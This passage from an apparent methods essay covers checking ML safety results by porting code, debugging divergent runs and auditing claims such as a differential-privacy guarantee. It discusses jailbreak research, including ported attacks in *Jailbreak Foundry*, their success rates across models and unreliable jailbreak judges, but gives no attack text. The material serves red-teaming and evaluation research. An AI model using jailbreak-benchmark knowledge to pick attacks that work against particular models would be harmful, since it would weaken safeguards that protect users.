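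Tuning a port makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose the published rate is 50% and the port's true rate is 40%. A test on 100 independent prompts would put the port within five points of the published rate about 18% of the time. If a researcher tries ten small changes, none of which affects the true rate, and tests each on new prompts, at least one version will come within five points about 86% of the time. The researcher may then keep that version and report a match.

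The repair pass in *Jailbreak Foundry* reran only ports that scored too low, so it carries a mild form of this risk. A porter can reduce the risk by basing each change on the paper or the original code instead of the score. The final report should list every version tried and give a score on prompts not used for tuning.

### Who is wrong when two versions differ

If two programs disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Some safety systems only need to detect the disagreement. According to Knight and Leveson, the Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much, because the crew had backup procedures. But a researcher who has to publish a number needs to know which program to correct.

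Voting among more versions is unreliable when they share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Sometimes two programs disagree although neither is wrong, and the specification needs correcting. The 1986 specification, for example, doesn't state which of two equivalent angles a program should compare with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires comparisons with limited precision, which can make the two methods disagree in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues counted a program as failing when it made a different choice from their reference program.

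A porter can usually find the cause of a disagreement by locating the first point where the two runs diverge:

1. Give both programs the same model, test cases and saved random draws, and pick one test case on which their verdicts differ.
2. List the points where both programs hold the same kind of data, such as the text sent to the model, each step of the search, the reply, and the text passed to the judge.
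3. Compare the data at a point near the middle. If they match, look later, and if they differ, look earlier. For a search with 50 steps, about six comparisons are enough.
4. Feed both programs identical data just before the first difference, to confirm that this step causes it.
5. Work out the correct output for that step from the paper or by hand, without relying on either program.
6. Correct the program that is wrong and run the whole comparison again, because the first difference may have hidden a later one.

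The halving in step 3 assumes that the runs stay different once they diverge. If two runs can diverge and later reach the same text again, the porter has to compare every step.

Comparing only the final outputs makes it much harder to find where programs begin to disagree. Hatton (1997) reports in *The T Experiments* that separately developed programs for processing seismic data agreed to six significant figures early in the calculation but only one by the end. He considered other causes and attributed the loss of agreement to software faults.

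### Auditing a claim instead of reproducing it

In an *audit*, a researcher derives a consequence of a claim and tests whether it holds for the program. An audit can reveal a fault that the original and every port share, because it does not use another program's score as the standard.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a method for training models with *differential privacy*. This is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one training example changes the trained model's behaviour very little. A number $\varepsilon$ measures how much privacy the model might lose, and a second number, $\delta$, allows for a small chance of a larger loss. Anyone who tries to detect whether a particular example was in the training data must then satisfy

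$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}} < e^{\varepsilon}$$

TPR is how often the attacker correctly detects the example, and FPR is how often the attacker reports it when it was absent. The method's developers claimed $\varepsilon = 0.21$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for a model that recognises handwritten digits. Since $e^{0.21}$ is about 1.23, this claim would limit TPR to about 1.23 times FPR, plus $\delta$.

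Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the MNIST digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model was trained on the extra image if its error on that image was below a fixed threshold. They chose the image and the threshold using separate models, which they discarded so the choice could not bias the test.

The attack made 4,922 correct detections and raised 174 false alarms. With that many false alarms, the claimed guarantee would allow only about 216 correct detections. After making a very cautious allowance for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

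The training method limits how much any one image can affect the model, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The code averaged over a batch of 4,096 images before applying the limit but calculated the noise as if the averaging came afterwards, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code.

Checking the accuracy would not have revealed the mistake in the official code. That code produced a model with 98.9% accuracy, as claimed, and a port with the same mistake would have matched it. A correct port would have added far more noise and scored well below 98.9%, so a researcher who compared only accuracies might have blamed the port and reintroduced the mistake while trying to fix it.

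An audit can refute a privacy guarantee but cannot confirm it. If the attack had failed with that image, another image or a better attack might still have succeeded. Auditing with only one trained model requires less computation, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes evidence that such audits underestimate privacy loss for some algorithms. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes also inspecting the program's internals, because algorithms built from many parts are hard to audit from inputs and outputs alone.

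Other safety claims can be audited if they imply a measurable limit. The script described earlier, which measures how far an attack changed each image, is a small audit. A success rate such as 69% implies no such limit on its own, so researchers have to check the components that produced it, such as the judge.

### Questions that a port cannot answer

A faithful port uses the original's definition of success, even if that definition is poor. Kim and colleagues found that language models used to mark exam answers gave weaker models too much credit, because the judges accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. A port with the same judge would reproduce the inflated marks. Researchers have to compare a jailbreak judge's verdicts with those of qualified people to find out whether it measures harm.

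The standard rule for attacks on images counts any changed label within the 8/255 bound as a success, on the assumption that a person would still see the original object. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled a model and gave them a short list of labels to choose from. The audience mostly agreed with the model, seeing a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Two images and a short list are only weak evidence against the assumption, but porting the attack would not have tested it at all.

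A match on one model is also poor evidence about other models. In *Jailbreak Foundry*'s standardised comparison, EquaCode succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 2% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B. Against GPT-5.1, the success rates of the 30 attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

A port also cannot show that no stronger attack exists. A better attack within the same bound removed most of the self-ensemble's original robust accuracy, and even a perfect reproduction of that accuracy would not have revealed the weakness. Testing for stronger attacks takes people who are trying to break the defence and have enough time and access to adapt their attacks to it.

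### Cheap reruns and costly ports

*On the Reproducibility of ML experiments* argues that matching a run bit for bit is pointless. It calls an experiment reproducible if other people can run it and reach the same conclusions, even if they get an accuracy of 87.8% instead of 88.2%. It also argues that time spent making two runs identical would be better spent testing whether the conclusion holds.

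An exact rerun isn't enough on its own, but it is the quickest way to find out whether any of the code, data or instructions needed to run the experiment are missing. It also gives anyone porting the code a fixed reference for debugging. If the original program's output keeps changing, it is hard to find where the port first differs from it. Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021) points out that publishing code and data doesn't guarantee a correct result, but that nobody can check the result without them. Tramèr and colleagues say the published code made their audit much simpler.

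Reruns and independent ports take very different amounts of time. Retraining one of the digit models takes about 30 seconds on a graphics card. An audit with 1,000 models, enough to refute the claimed guarantee with 99% confidence, takes about eight hours. Knight and Leveson's students spent an average of about 48 hours each on reading, design and debugging. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing several versions has always multiplied the cost, and that language models have made each version much cheaper. But a port is worth less as a check if it shares the original's mistakes.

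It makes sense to rerun the original code first, because this takes little effort and can uncover a missing setting before anyone spends days on a port. If an important decision depends on the result, someone who has not read the original code should write the next port. If AI agents write it, they should also use a different model. The porter should open the original code only after recording the first score, because reading it earlier would make a match less informative.
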